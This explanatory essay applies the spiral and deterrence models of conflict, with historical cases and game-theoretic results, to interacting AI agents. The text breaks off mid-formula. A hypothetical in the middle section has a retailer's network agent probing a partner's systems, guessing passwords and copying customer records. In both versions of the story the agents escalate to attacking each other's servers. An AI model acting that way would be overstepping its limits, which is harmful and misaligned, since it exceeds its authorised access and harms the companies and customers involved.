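# The spiral model and the deterrence model of conflict, applied to interacting AI agents

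## What are the spiral model and the deterrence model?

The spiral model and the deterrence model come from the study of international relations, and each explains how a wrong belief about an adversary can lead to conflict. In the spiral model, each side misreads the other's defensive moves as hostile, and each side's reply confirms the other's fear. In the deterrence model, an aggressor attacks because it believes the other side lacks the strength or the will to resist. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1976) contrasted the two models in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

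Scholars built both models to explain how governments behave, but the models can apply to any two parties that can hurt each other, cannot be sure of each other's aims and have no authority above them to keep the peace. Two AI agents can be in that position. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by acting, observing the result and acting again, without a person approving each step. Many agents have an opponent model, which is an internal estimate, learned or built in, of what another agent wants, believes and will do. Saying that an agent "believes" its opponent is hostile is shorthand for saying that this estimate represents the opponent as hostile.

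### The security dilemma

The spiral model rests on an older idea, the security dilemma, a situation in which what one actor does to become safer makes others less safe, even if nobody wants conflict. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced the problem to anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority above states enforces agreements between them. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but attributed it to fear and universal human sinfulness.

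Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained the dilemma by comparing states with householders. A householder can bar the windows or move to a safer street without alarming anyone but burglars. States seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid foreign coasts, stop foreign trade and cut off foreign colonies, whatever British ministers intended. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so even a neighbour who trusts the present government has to think about the next one.

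Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), called the security dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model. A country that fears a neighbour's new fleet can be rational, because the fleet really does make it less safe. Its leaders make a mistake when they then take the fleet as proof that the neighbour means to attack.

### Two types and three games

An actor's type is the set of private facts about it, mainly its preferences, that others must guess. The debate between the two models mostly concerns two types. A security-seeker prefers peace to attacking, as long as it believes the other side will not attack. An expansionist would attack for gain even if it felt safe.

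Three games from game theory show the difference between the two models precisely. In each, two players choose simultaneously whether to hold back or attack. The numbers give each player's ranking of the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the row player's rank first.

The stag hunt represents two security-seekers: each prefers peace if the other is peaceful, and conflict if the other is aggressive.

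| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Attack | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Chicken represents a test of nerve: each wants to stand firm if the other yields, and to yield if the other stands firm.

| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Attack | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both prefer mutual peace to mutual conflict.

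| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Attack | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag together, but any one of them may run off after a rabbit and cost the rest their meal. Cooperating to catch the stag represents peace, which is everyone's first choice but can still fail. A hunter may doubt that his companions understand the situation or can resist a rabbit, and saying so makes them more likely to leave their posts. The size of the loss from being let down also matters a great deal. Jervis thought the fear of exploitation drove the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. For example, a hunter who will starve unless he eats today may take the rabbit even though he trusts the others.

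Threats work better in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player in chicken prefers yielding to mutual conflict. Deterrence depends on that ranking. Jervis argued that when mutual conflict is not the other side's worst outcome, coercion will probably fail at first, because the other side can refuse, and will later convince that side that the coercer is aggressive. In a single round, an expansionist with the prisoner's dilemma ranking attacks however firm its target looks. Firmness can stop an expansionist with the chicken ranking, because it attacks only when it expects its target to give way.

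Real actors fit these types only loosely. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) observed that almost every state will improve its position when it can do so easily and safely, and he reserved the word "aggressive" for states willing to run serious risks to expand. Some governments also expand to feel secure. He cited Henry Kissinger's argument that revolutionary regimes are disruptive because they are too insecure to be reassured. Concessions to such a regime may be as dangerous as concessions to a conqueror, even though the regime's motive is defence.

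### How each conflict unfolds

A spiral starts when a frightened government adds to its arms or alliances. Its leaders know they plan no attack, and they assume the neighbour knows this too. But the neighbour sees only a greater capacity to harm it, and arms in response. Because the first government's leaders assume the neighbour knows they are no threat, they see no defensive reason for its build-up. They conclude that it is hostile and arm further. The neighbour's leaders reason the same way. Each government misjudges the other's intentions and fails to see how its own conduct looks to the other.

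Jervis found a clear example in the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of guilt.

MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), describe the same cycle in terms of punishment. One side punishes the other to improve its behaviour. The other side behaves worse, so the first decides that the punishment was too mild and increases it. Under this model, the remedy is conciliation, which means offering rewards, meeting legitimate grievances and using threats sparingly.

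In the deterrence model, a government underestimates an expansionist state's hostility, mistakes its demands for limited grievances and grants some of them. The government means this as goodwill, but the expansionist sees weakness and demands more. When the government finally resolves to resist and says so, the expansionist does not believe the warning, goes too far and sets off a war. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes identify two misperceptions: the appeaser believes that concessions will satisfy the aggressor, and the aggressor later believes that the appeaser is bluffing. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) emphasized the aggressor's misjudgment of the defender's resolve, an error that the defender's own mistakes may encourage. The model prescribes firmness, backed by credible threats, and no concessions under pressure. Jervis also called the spiral and deterrence models the World War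 I and World War II models, after the crisis of July 1914 and the appeasement of Hitler that led to Munich in 1938, but warned that they only approximate those cases.

The two models prescribe opposite policies, and choosing the wrong one can make a conflict worse. A threat that would stop an expansionist confirms a security-seeker's worst fears, while a concession that would calm a security-seeker gives an expansionist a reason to press on. Jervis thought that leaders who are alert to the security dilemma are more likely to make the second mistake and treat an aggressor as though it were merely insecure. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, threats and rewards would both work in some disputes and neither would in others. The choice matters when one would work and the other would make things worse, which the notes say happens often.

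In an interview with War on the Rocks, Jervis recalled a conference on deterrence at Berkeley in about 1964, where Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of nuclear bargaining, and Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, gave public talks. The conference took place during the big debate about deterrence theory that Jervis's chapter later took up. He eventually concluded that supporters of the two models disagreed less about theory than about what the adversary wanted. That seems right, because someone can accept that threats provoke a frightened adversary and that concessions embolden a greedy one, and still not know which kind they are facing.

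The two processes can also occur together. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes describes spirals that begin when one side bullies the other because it thinks the other is cowardly. Past appeasement can produce that contempt, so these spirals also fit the deterrence model. They tend to be slow, or to stop, because the bully knows it is doing harm and the victim's resistance shows that the victim is not a coward.

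### Offence, defence and what the other side can see

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to protect one's own. The advantage has a long-run and a short-run aspect.

The long-run aspect is the cost of defence relative to attack. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking power, each side can restore its safety with a smaller addition than the one that alarmed it, and the arms race levels off. For example, if every reply is half the size of the move before it, ten new units lead to a reply of five, then two and a half, and the two sides add twenty units in total. If every reply has to be larger than the last move, the total grows without limit. The short-run aspect is whether striking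 first brings an advantage. If it does, a frightened government has reason to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger, and its neighbour knows this.

The other variable is whether offensive and defensive measures look different. A country that relies on fortresses does little to frighten its neighbours, because fortresses can't be used to invade them. Most weapons are harder to classify. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis conceded that Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, made its 1973 attack on Israel possible. But where the difference is visible and defence is at least as strong as offence, states that want only security can recognise one another by what they build, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to acquire the means to attack.

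Together the variables give four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive measures look alike | Doubly dangerous: even security-seekers act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| Offensive and defensive measures look different | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed; its targets get some warning | Doubly stable |

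Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the top right-hand box.

### One scan, two conflicts

Suppose a retailer and a parcel carrier connect their computer networks so that orders can pass between them. Each company runs an AI agent that guards its network and may block traffic, change passwords and probe other machines. The retailer's agent starts scanning the carrier's systems, sending messages to one machine after another to find out which services answer and which run outdated software. The traffic can look the same whether the agent is checking if an intruder could reach the retailer through the carrier or looking for a way to break into the carrier itself.

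In the spiral version, the retailer's agent is a security-seeker that has noticed odd traffic on the shared connection. The carrier's agent has no record of that traffic. Its opponent model shifts towards "preparing a break-in", so it revokes the retailer's passwords and scans the retailer's machines in return. The retailer's agent now sees that its partner has cut it off and begun probing its machines, as an attacker might, and its own estimate shifts the same way. After two or three more rounds, one of the agents disables the other company's server to avoid being hit first. A message explaining the first scan, or a less drastic reply to it, might have ended the conflict on the first night.

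In the deterrence version, the retailer's agent is after the carrier's customer records, and it scans partly to see how the carrier's agent will respond. The carrier's agent takes the scan for a routine audit and even grants wider access to help it along. The retailer's agent lowers its estimate that the carrier will resist, tries some passwords and gets in. When the carrier's agent finally threatens to cut the connection and retaliate, the retailer's agent concludes from its opponent model that the threat is a bluff, and it keeps copying records until both networks are under attack. An immediate block, which did the damage in the spiral version, would probably have worked here. Granting wider access was also an especially risky concession. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes warn against giving away resources that add to the other side's strength, and every password the intruder holds makes its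 next demand easier to enforce.

Scanning serves both attack and defence, so if a break-in takes minutes and a repair takes days, the two agents are in the top left-hand box of the table. The carrier's agent does have one reply that falls outside that box. It can repair its own outdated software, which makes theft harder without threatening anyone.

### Conflicts without misperception

Jervis used "misperception" broadly, to include wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgements of how others will react, but he did not think it caused all conflict. He argued that rising hostility on both sides does not show that the spiral model applies. Tension between Japan and the United States grew throughout the 1930s, and each side often misread the other. But Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its domination of China, which the United States would fight rather than accept.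 Their threats mostly revealed an existing conflict between their aims.

Historians can disagree about which model fits a conflict. Jervis contrasted two readings of the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted the war, and that the French and British governments enlarged a trivial dispute by trying to settle it. Geoffrey Blainey replied that mastery of North America had been at stake from the start, and that the opening moves were small only because each side underestimated the other's willingness to fight. Higonnet therefore saw a spiral where Blainey saw a real conflict of interest, made worse by the error central to the deterrence model.

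A government can even start a war with a fairly accurate view of its chances. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the odds of victory at about even and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Japan's leaders judged the gamble better than waiting because their military position was getting worse. Similarly, suppose the retailer plans to set up its own delivery service and needs the carrier's route data to do it, but the carrier would rather lose the contract than hand the data over. The two network agents will then fight over the files even if both opponent models are exactly right.

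## What do July 1914 and Munich 1938 show?

July 1914 is the standard example of a spiral, and Munich of failed deterrence. Calling 1914 a spiral implies that the powers would have kept the peace had they feared one another less, and calling Munich a failure of deterrence implies that an earlier and firmer threat would have stopped Hitler. Historians dispute both counterfactual claims.

### July 1914 as a spiral

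On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb in Sarajevo killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and Germany promised its ally full support. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, then invaded Belgium to reach France. Britain, a guarantor of Belgian neutrality, declared war on Germany on 4 August.

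The spiral reading of July 1914 begins years earlier. France and Russia had been allies since 1894, and Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. British ministers thought these agreements made Britain safer, but German leaders thought their country was being encircled. In the spring of 1914, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, approved secret naval talks with Russia. According to Mombauer (2016), in *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, Grey feared that Russia might otherwise strike a bargain with Germany. A spy in the Russian embassy in London revealed the talks to the Germans. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, believed they completed the encirclement and lost what little trust he had in Grey.

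Beliefs about warfare made this fear more dangerous. Van Evera, in *Cult of the Offensive* (1984), argued that Europeans had overlooked evidence from recent wars that new weapons strongly favoured the defender. Every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. Van Evera reasoned that a government that thinks attack has the advantage will want to mobilise or strike first. It will also hide its plans and grievances to avoid provoking a first strike by someone else, which leaves diplomats with less information. In the traditional account, Germany's war plan required it to beat France before Russia could bring up its full army, so once Russia mobilised, every day of talks made the plan less likely to work.

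### Did German leaders want the war?

In the 1960s the historian Fritz Fischer argued instead that German leaders had been planning a war of aggression since a "War Council" on 8 December 1912 (William Mulligan, *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, 1914-1918-online). They feared for Germany's stability at home and its position abroad, and their own policies had damaged both. By the 1970s most historians accepted this view.

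Fischer's evidence that Germany had a long-standing plan for war has not held up well. He cited a memorandum to show that Bethmann wanted to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war. Marc Trachtenberg checked the memorandum in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) and found that Bethmann had called the army's and navy's proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and had forbidden any press campaign for them. In 1988 Fischer denied ever having claimed that Germany planned the war long in advance.

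Even if German leaders had not planned a war since 1912, they may still have chosen one in July 1914. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argued that they provoked the war to dominate Europe, that they knew it would probably be long and bloody, and that fear of their enemies moving first was not why they attacked. There is good evidence that at least some of them expected a hard war. Helmuth von Moltke, who commanded the army in 1914, had predicted in 1905 that even a war against France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle". Lieber's conclusion also bears on the spiral model in general, because the model drew heavily on 1914. In *Correspondence*, Lieber and the political scientist Jack Snyder debated what the new history means for defensive realism, the school of thought built around the security dilemma (Snyder and Lieber, 2008).

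Even if Lieber is right that German leaders did not fear an imminent attack, they could still have feared that the balance of power would turn against them. A war fought to forestall such a shift is called preventive, as distinct from a pre-emptive war, which forestalls an attack that seems about to come. Bethmann later admitted that 1914 had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war. His generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

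*New Light on 1914?* contains a disagreement about what that admission implies. Dale Copeland argued that German leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, while French and Russian leaders would rather have kept things as they were. Stephen Schuker added that the Germans had no intelligence that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Jervis, who introduced the exchange, thought German fears did not look unreasonable. Trachtenberg found similar thinking in Paris, where General Édouard de Castelnau, the army's second-ranking officer, wrote on 30 July that France would never find a strategically better occasion. Copeland answered that by then the French and Russians expected war within days.

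In *Better Now Than Later*, Snyder (2014) asked why all the continental powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war, when a shift in power that hurts one side should give the other a reason to wait. He attributed this to worries about allies and to domestic politics. In *Correspondence*, Snyder and Levy (2015) debated whether all the powers really had seen 1914 as the best time to fight. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spread responsibility for the war more widely, assigning large shares to Russian mobilisation and French policy.

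Germany in 1914 is hard to classify as either a security-seeker or an expansionist. Its leaders never felt safe, so nobody can observe what they would have done if they had. The spiral model explains the years before the war, when each alliance and army bill alarmed another power, better than it explains the decisions of July.

### Britain's late warning

If German leaders were willing to fight France and Russia but not Britain as well, the war was partly a deterrence failure. Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014) describes an earlier case in which deterrence worked. On 8 December 1912, the threat of British intervention kept Germany from backing Austria-Hungary in a war over Serbia, and three days later the loss of German support dissuaded Austria-Hungary from attacking. Fischer, however, treats the War Council of 8 December, which the Kaiser called in anger at the British warning,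 as a decision for war.

In July 1914 Grey gave no comparably clear warning until late in the crisis. Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, wrote on 25 July that Germany might hesitate if it understood that Britain would fight beside France and Russia. David Lloyd George, then a Cabinet minister, later blamed Grey for not saying so early enough. But Grey could not promise that Britain would fight without the Cabinet's agreement, and most ministers favoured neutrality, according to History News Network's *Hard Truths about Britain's Entry into World War I*. The Cabinet reached agreement only when Germany was about to invade Belgium.

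Mombauer doubts that a clearer warning would have changed anything. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, repeatedly told his superiors that Britain would side with France, and they ignored him. She thinks they would have liked Britain to stay neutral but were going ahead regardless.

Two episodes make me̶n̶ less certain of that.

On 29 July Grey privately warned Lichnowsky that Britain might not stand aside if France entered the war, and within hours of the news reaching Berlin, Bethmann was urging Austria-Hungary to accept mediation. On 1 August a telegram from Lichnowsky wrongly suggested that Britain would stay neutral if Germany left France alone. The Kaiser was elated, according to The Gazette's *World War 1*, although he was still set on attacking Russia. Bethmann and the Kaiser both cared what Britain would do, but that does not prove that a warning three weeks earlier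 would have stopped Germany from backing its ally.

### Fashoda and the naval race

Jervis contrasted two other cases to show that pressure can succeed in one dispute and backfire in another. In July 1898 a small French expedition reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, to claim the area for France. A much larger British force arrived in September. Britain refused to bargain until the French left, and it readied its fleet for war. France withdrew its men in November. A strict spiral theorist would expect that humiliation to start a cycle of hostility. But French leaders decided they could not oppose both Britain and Germany at once, and in 1904 they signed the Entente Cordiale with Britain.

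Germany began building a battle fleet in the same year as Fashoda. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz expected Britain to be more accommodating if the fleet could endanger the Royal Navy. Britain built more ships instead and moved closer to France and Russia. When the British suggested limits on naval spending in 1906, Kaiser Wilhelm II thought the offer was a trick to stop Germany from building a big fleet. Mombauer writes that by 1912 Grey was convinced that the German navy might attack without warning.

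The stakes help explain the difference. France could give up a fort on the Nile and lose little, so yielding was better than fighting. Britain depended on the sea for its food and its empire, and could not let a rival take control of the sea. Conciliation did not end the naval race either. By 1913 Britain had won it and Germany was spending its money on the army instead. Crowe thought relations had improved partly because the two governments had stopped discussing arms limits. The race soured relations for years, but it was largely over before the July crisis began.

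### Munich 1938

In September 1938 Hitler threatened to attack Czechoslovakia unless it gave up the Sudetenland, a border region with about three million German speakers. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany three times. At Munich, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take the region without giving Czechoslovakia a say. German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. Britain then promised to defend Poland. Hitler invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

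In the usual reading, Chamberlain mistook Hitler, an expansionist, for a man with limited grievances, and his concessions led Hitler to discount Britain's promise to defend Poland. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that their enemies were "little worms" whom he had seen at Munich, which gives some support to the claim about Poland. Czechoslovakia also lost its border fortifications under the agreement, and Germany gained the Czech arms factories through its later occupation.

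Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, rejected the first point. They argued that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. In their account, these leaders believed that the military balance had shifted in Germany's favour by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) responded in *Correspondence*. One difficulty for Ripsman and Levy's argument is that Chamberlain, after first meeting Hitler, wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man who would keep his word. Chamberlain may have wanted time to rearm and also hoped never to need the weapons.

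If Ripsman and Levy are right, Chamberlain did not misjudge Hitler, so Munich lacks one of the deterrence model's two misperceptions. Hitler could still have underestimated British resolve, because a government that gives ground to buy time looks much like one that gives ground out of weakness.

It is also unclear whether any threat would have stopped Hitler. In late September 1938, as the Royal Navy mobilised, he put off his attack and accepted a conference, so threats could at least affect his timing. He reportedly complained afterwards that Chamberlain had spoiled his entry into Prague. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis concluded that the Second World War would have come even if nobody had misjudged anyone. If so, firmness in 1938 might have led to an earlier war, perhaps on better terms for Hitler's enemies, rather than to peace. This supports being ready to fight Hitler more than it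 supports the belief that threats would have deterred him.

### Two wars are not a sample

Even if historians settled the debates over both cases, we couldn't use them to estimate how often firmness or concession leads to war. People remember July 1914 and Munich because world wars followed. Crises that ended quietly are much less famous, whichever policy the governments chose.

| Policy | Crises | Wars | Share ending in war |
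|---|---|---|---|
| Standing firm | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Making concessions | 20 | 5 | 25% |

In this example, crises met with concessions ended in war five times as often as crises met with firmness. A historian who studied only the ten wars would find five after each policy and might conclude that the policies were equally risky. If the numbers of crises were swapped between the two policies, the result would reverse, but the list of wars would stay the same. Even the full table would not prove that the policy caused the difference, because governments choose when to stand firm. A government that threatens only opponents it expects to back down will have a good record even if its threats have little effect.

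The same problem affects claims about misperception. Jervis pointed out that scholars prefer studying wars to studying peace, so they know little about how accurately leaders see one another in peaceful years. If leaders misjudge their rivals just as badly in those years, finding misperceptions before a war does not show that misperception caused it.

Leaders use the cases anyway. Jeffrey Record, an American defence scholar, judged that no historical event had influenced US decisions to use force after 1945 more than the appeasement of Hitler. In 1956 the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, likened Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to the dictators of the 1930s before sending troops to Suez. Grey also reasoned by analogy in July 1914, when he proposed a conference of ambassadors because one in London had contained the Balkan crisis of 1912–13. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's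 *Rethinking the "Lessons" of the First World War* (2018) warns that people often search the past for lessons that support what they already believe. Someone who thinks the adversary is like Hitler will remember Munich and become more confident, without having learned anything new about the adversary.

### What a larger set of crises adds

In *What Is Escalation?* (2024), Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues examined 475 international crises since 1918. Human experts and a language model coded written accounts of each crisis into a sequence of events, covering 140 kinds of behaviour and detail. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict how many steps of a crisis remained, and tested it on crises left out of the training. They counted an act as escalatory if it raised the predicted number and de-escalatory if it lowered it.

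Ultimatums, broken-off talks, mobilisations and weapons tests tended to come when a crisis was far from over, while mediation and unconditional offers tended to come nearer the end. This pattern resembles a spiral, but heavy fighting, retreats and large gains of territory were also signs that the end was near, and a new military alliance was the strongest sign of a longer crisis. Douglass and colleagues thought a bargaining account fitted better, in which both sides learn from battles who is likely to win, and new alliances make the outcome less certain.

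They found little support for either model in its classic form and, in particular, little evidence that states backed down because an adversary had escalated. States more often escalated when the other side did.

That is a reason not to expect threats to work in the middle of a crisis, but it does not settle the argument. Douglass and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Mediation, for example, may come late because a crisis is already winding down. They also measure how long a crisis lasts, not how much harm it does, so a quick conquest can count as de-escalation. Two frightened states seeking security would mirror each other, and so would two states with a real dispute. A threat that prevents a crisis never enters the data, and the researchers allow that deterrence may have much of its effect before a crisis begins.

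### From governments to artificial agents

These cases are most useful for suggesting mechanisms to look for in AI agents. Grey could not give a firm warning before his Cabinet agreed. An AI agent that needs a person's approval before it retaliates could face the same problem, and its opponent might mistake the delay for a lack of will. The Anglo-Russian naval talks frightened Germany, which had secretly learned of them. A private channel between two agents might frighten a third in the same way. German generals wanted to fight before Russia completed its rearmament, due in 1917. An agent that predicts a rival will soon receive a large upgrade could have a similar reason to act now, even if it expects no immediate attack.

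None of this shows how often such things will happen, which depends on how developers train the agents, what the agents can do to each other and who can step in. Historians can't rerun July 1914, but researchers can measure the frequency for a particular pair of agents by starting them from the same position a thousand times and changing a single message. They should also check whether the famous cases affect the results. Language models learn from text in which Munich appears far more often than the many crises that passed without serious consequences, so a model might treat an ordinary dispute as a choice between appeasing an aggressor and setting off an unintended world war.

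## When does fear alone make two peaceful agents fight?

In a real case such as July 1914, fear and ambition are hard to tell apart. Researchers can separate them in a mathematical model by assuming that both players are security-seekers who have some doubt about each other, then working out whether they fight anyway.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd put the spiral model into this form. His *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) showed that an arms build-up can rationally frighten a neighbour, without any psychological bias on either side. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky extended the approach to players who meet repeatedly in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2023). They distinguish three causes of conflict that the word "misperception" often covers. Mistrust is uncertainty about the other side's preferences or capabilities. Misperception, in their narrow sense,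 is an error in observing what the other side did. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the other side has observed or believes about oneself.

Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding can all arise between the retailer's and carrier's network agents. The carrier's agent mistrusts the retailer's agent if it does not know whether the retailer's agent is seeking the customer records. It misperceives a harmless software check if it logs the check as a break-in. The retailer's agent misunderstands the carrier's response if it cannot see that log entry and takes the response for an unprovoked attack.

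### How much mistrust can peace survive?

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's basic game, two players choose at the same moment whether to hold back or attack. A security-seeker's payoffs are:

| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | −l |
| Attack | g | 0 |

The first-strike advantage, g, is the payoff from attacking an opponent that holds back. The second-strike disadvantage, l, is the loss from holding back while the opponent attacks. Both are measured against mutual conflict, which is worth 0. Because g is below 1 and l is above 0, the game is a stag hunt. In this model, an expansionist attacks no matter what. Mistrust, μ, is the probability that a player assigns to its opponent being an expansionist.

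Suppose a security-seeker expects any other security-seeker to hold back. If it holds back as well, it gets 1 with probability 1 − μ and −l with probability μ. If it attacks, it gets g with probability 1 − μ and 0 otherwise. Holding back is at least as good when

(1 − μ) − μl ≥ (1 − μ)g.

Solving for μ gives the highest mistrust compatible with peace:

μ ≤ 1 / (1 + l/(1 − g)).

The highest level of mistrust at which peace can hold depends on the ratio of two losses. A player that trusts an expansionist loses l, and a player that attacks a security-seeker loses 1 − g. With l = 1 and g = 0.5, the limit is one third. If g rises to 0.8, a player loses only 0.2 by attacking a security-seeker, and the limit falls to one sixth. If l rises to 4 while g stays at 0.5, the limit falls to one ninth. In all of these cases, a security-seeker does not want to attack a player that it trusts. If l were 0,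 a security-seeker would have no reason to attack unless it was certain that the other player was an expansionist. Kydd likewise noted that security-seekers in his model risk war only if striking first brings an advantage.

For peace, each agent's estimate of the chance that the other is an expansionist must be below the limit. Suppose the limit is one third and everyone knows that the carrier's agent is peaceful, but the carrier's agent sees a 40% chance that the retailer's agent is an expansionist. The carrier's agent then attacks. The retailer's agent knows about the 40%, so it expects the attack and attacks too, despite trusting the carrier's agent completely.

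Low mistrust makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to attack, attacking is the best reply even when both are almost certainly security-seekers.

### How a little fear spreads

With only two types, peace is possible whenever expansionists are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that this need not hold once security-seekers differ in their reluctance to fight. In their model, two governments decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. A government that stays unarmed while the other builds suffers a large loss, and one that builds alone makes a small gain. A government whose cost is less than that gain builds whatever the other does.

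Suppose the cost of building weapons is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across governments, the loss from being the only unarmed side is 12, and the gain from being the only armed side is 0.5. Then 5% of governments build regardless of what the other side does. A government facing a 5% chance of new weapons next door will build if its own cost is below about 1.1, which raises the share of builders to 11%. At that higher risk, governments with slightly higher costs build too, and the share climbs to 17%, 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and finally 100%. Every government arms, although 95% of them most wanted neither side to build. With a smaller gain, the chain takes more steps but still ends with every government arming.

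The chain needs enough governments at each level of reluctance to frighten those at the next. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. For every cost c, the share of governments with costs up to c, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, must be at least c. If too few governments have low costs, the chain stops. It can also stop at governments that would not build even if they were sure the other side would, a case worked out in *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011). If the loss in the example drops from 12 to 8, governments with costs above 8 never build, and the chain stops at 20%.

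Jervis suspected that spirals happen partly because the people in them do not understand them, but the governments in this model arm because they understand the spiral perfectly.

Talking can still help, even though every government wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which the governments most reluctant to arm and the most aggressive ones both send a dovish message, while those in between send a hawkish one. If both governments send hawkish messages, neither arms, because the most aggressive governments never send that message. If one sends a hawkish message and the other a dovish one, both arm. If both send dovish messages, the reluctant governments hold back and the aggressive ones arm.

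The in-between governments accept a higher risk of facing new weapons because they badly want to know what the other side will do. Once they identify themselves, fear can no longer spread through them to other governments. If governments that arm regardless are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. Talk works here because the governments' problem is that they don't know each other's preferences, but Baliga and Sjöström point out that it can't fix a faulty warning system.

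### When a peaceful act looks hostile

In Kydd's 1997 model, each state is either greedy or security-seeking, and each receives private intelligence about the other that may be wrong. A state therefore doesn't know what its neighbour wants or what its neighbour thinks of it. Some security-seekers receive alarming reports and build weapons out of fear. Suppose 20% of states are greedy and build, and a quarter of the security-seekers also build. Half of all builders are then greedy, so a neighbour that sees a build-up is right to raise its estimate of the chance that the builder is greedy from 20% to 50%. This still leaves the security-seekers that built out of fear worse off.

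Acemoglu and Wolitzky put the error into the observation of an act. One player moves first, and the other sees a signal of that move before replying. An attack always looks like an attack, but a peaceful act looks hostile with probability π. If μ is the observer's mistrust beforehand, its mistrust after a hostile-looking signal is

1 / (1 + π(1 − μ)/μ).

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose there are 100 first movers, of which 10 are expansionists, and all 10 look hostile. If π is 0.1, 9 of the 90 security-seekers also look hostile, so the observer's mistrust after a hostile-looking act is 10 out of 19, or about 53%. With l = 1 and g = 0.5, this is above the limit of one third, so even a peaceful observer retaliates. If π is 0.3, 27 security-seekers look hostile, and mistrust rises only to 10 out of 37, or about 27%. This is below the limit, so the observer holds back and peace continues.

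| Chance that a peaceful act looks hostile | Mistrust after a hostile-looking act | Observer's reply | How often two security-seekers clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | Attack | 1% |
| 10% | 53% | Attack | 10% |
| 20% | 36% | Attack | 20% |
| 30% | 27% | Hold back | Never |

Rarer errors can do more harm because people take a reliable alarm seriously. In this example, clashes become more frequent as π rises to about 22%. At that point, the observer stops believing the alarm and the clashes end. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this result "so-so signals are worst" and credit it to the political scientist James Fearon.

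An observer that ignores alarms also holds back when a real expansionist attacks. Increasing the noise from π = 0.1 to π = 0.3 raises the expected payoff of a peaceful first mover, whose acts can be misread, from 0.62 to 0.80, but lowers the observer's from about 0.86 to 0.80.

Taking turns can itself make peace easier. If the observer matches whatever it sees, a first mover that attacks always ends up in mutual conflict and never collects g. It holds back when its own mistrust is no higher than

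1 / (1 + l/(1 − π(1 + l))).

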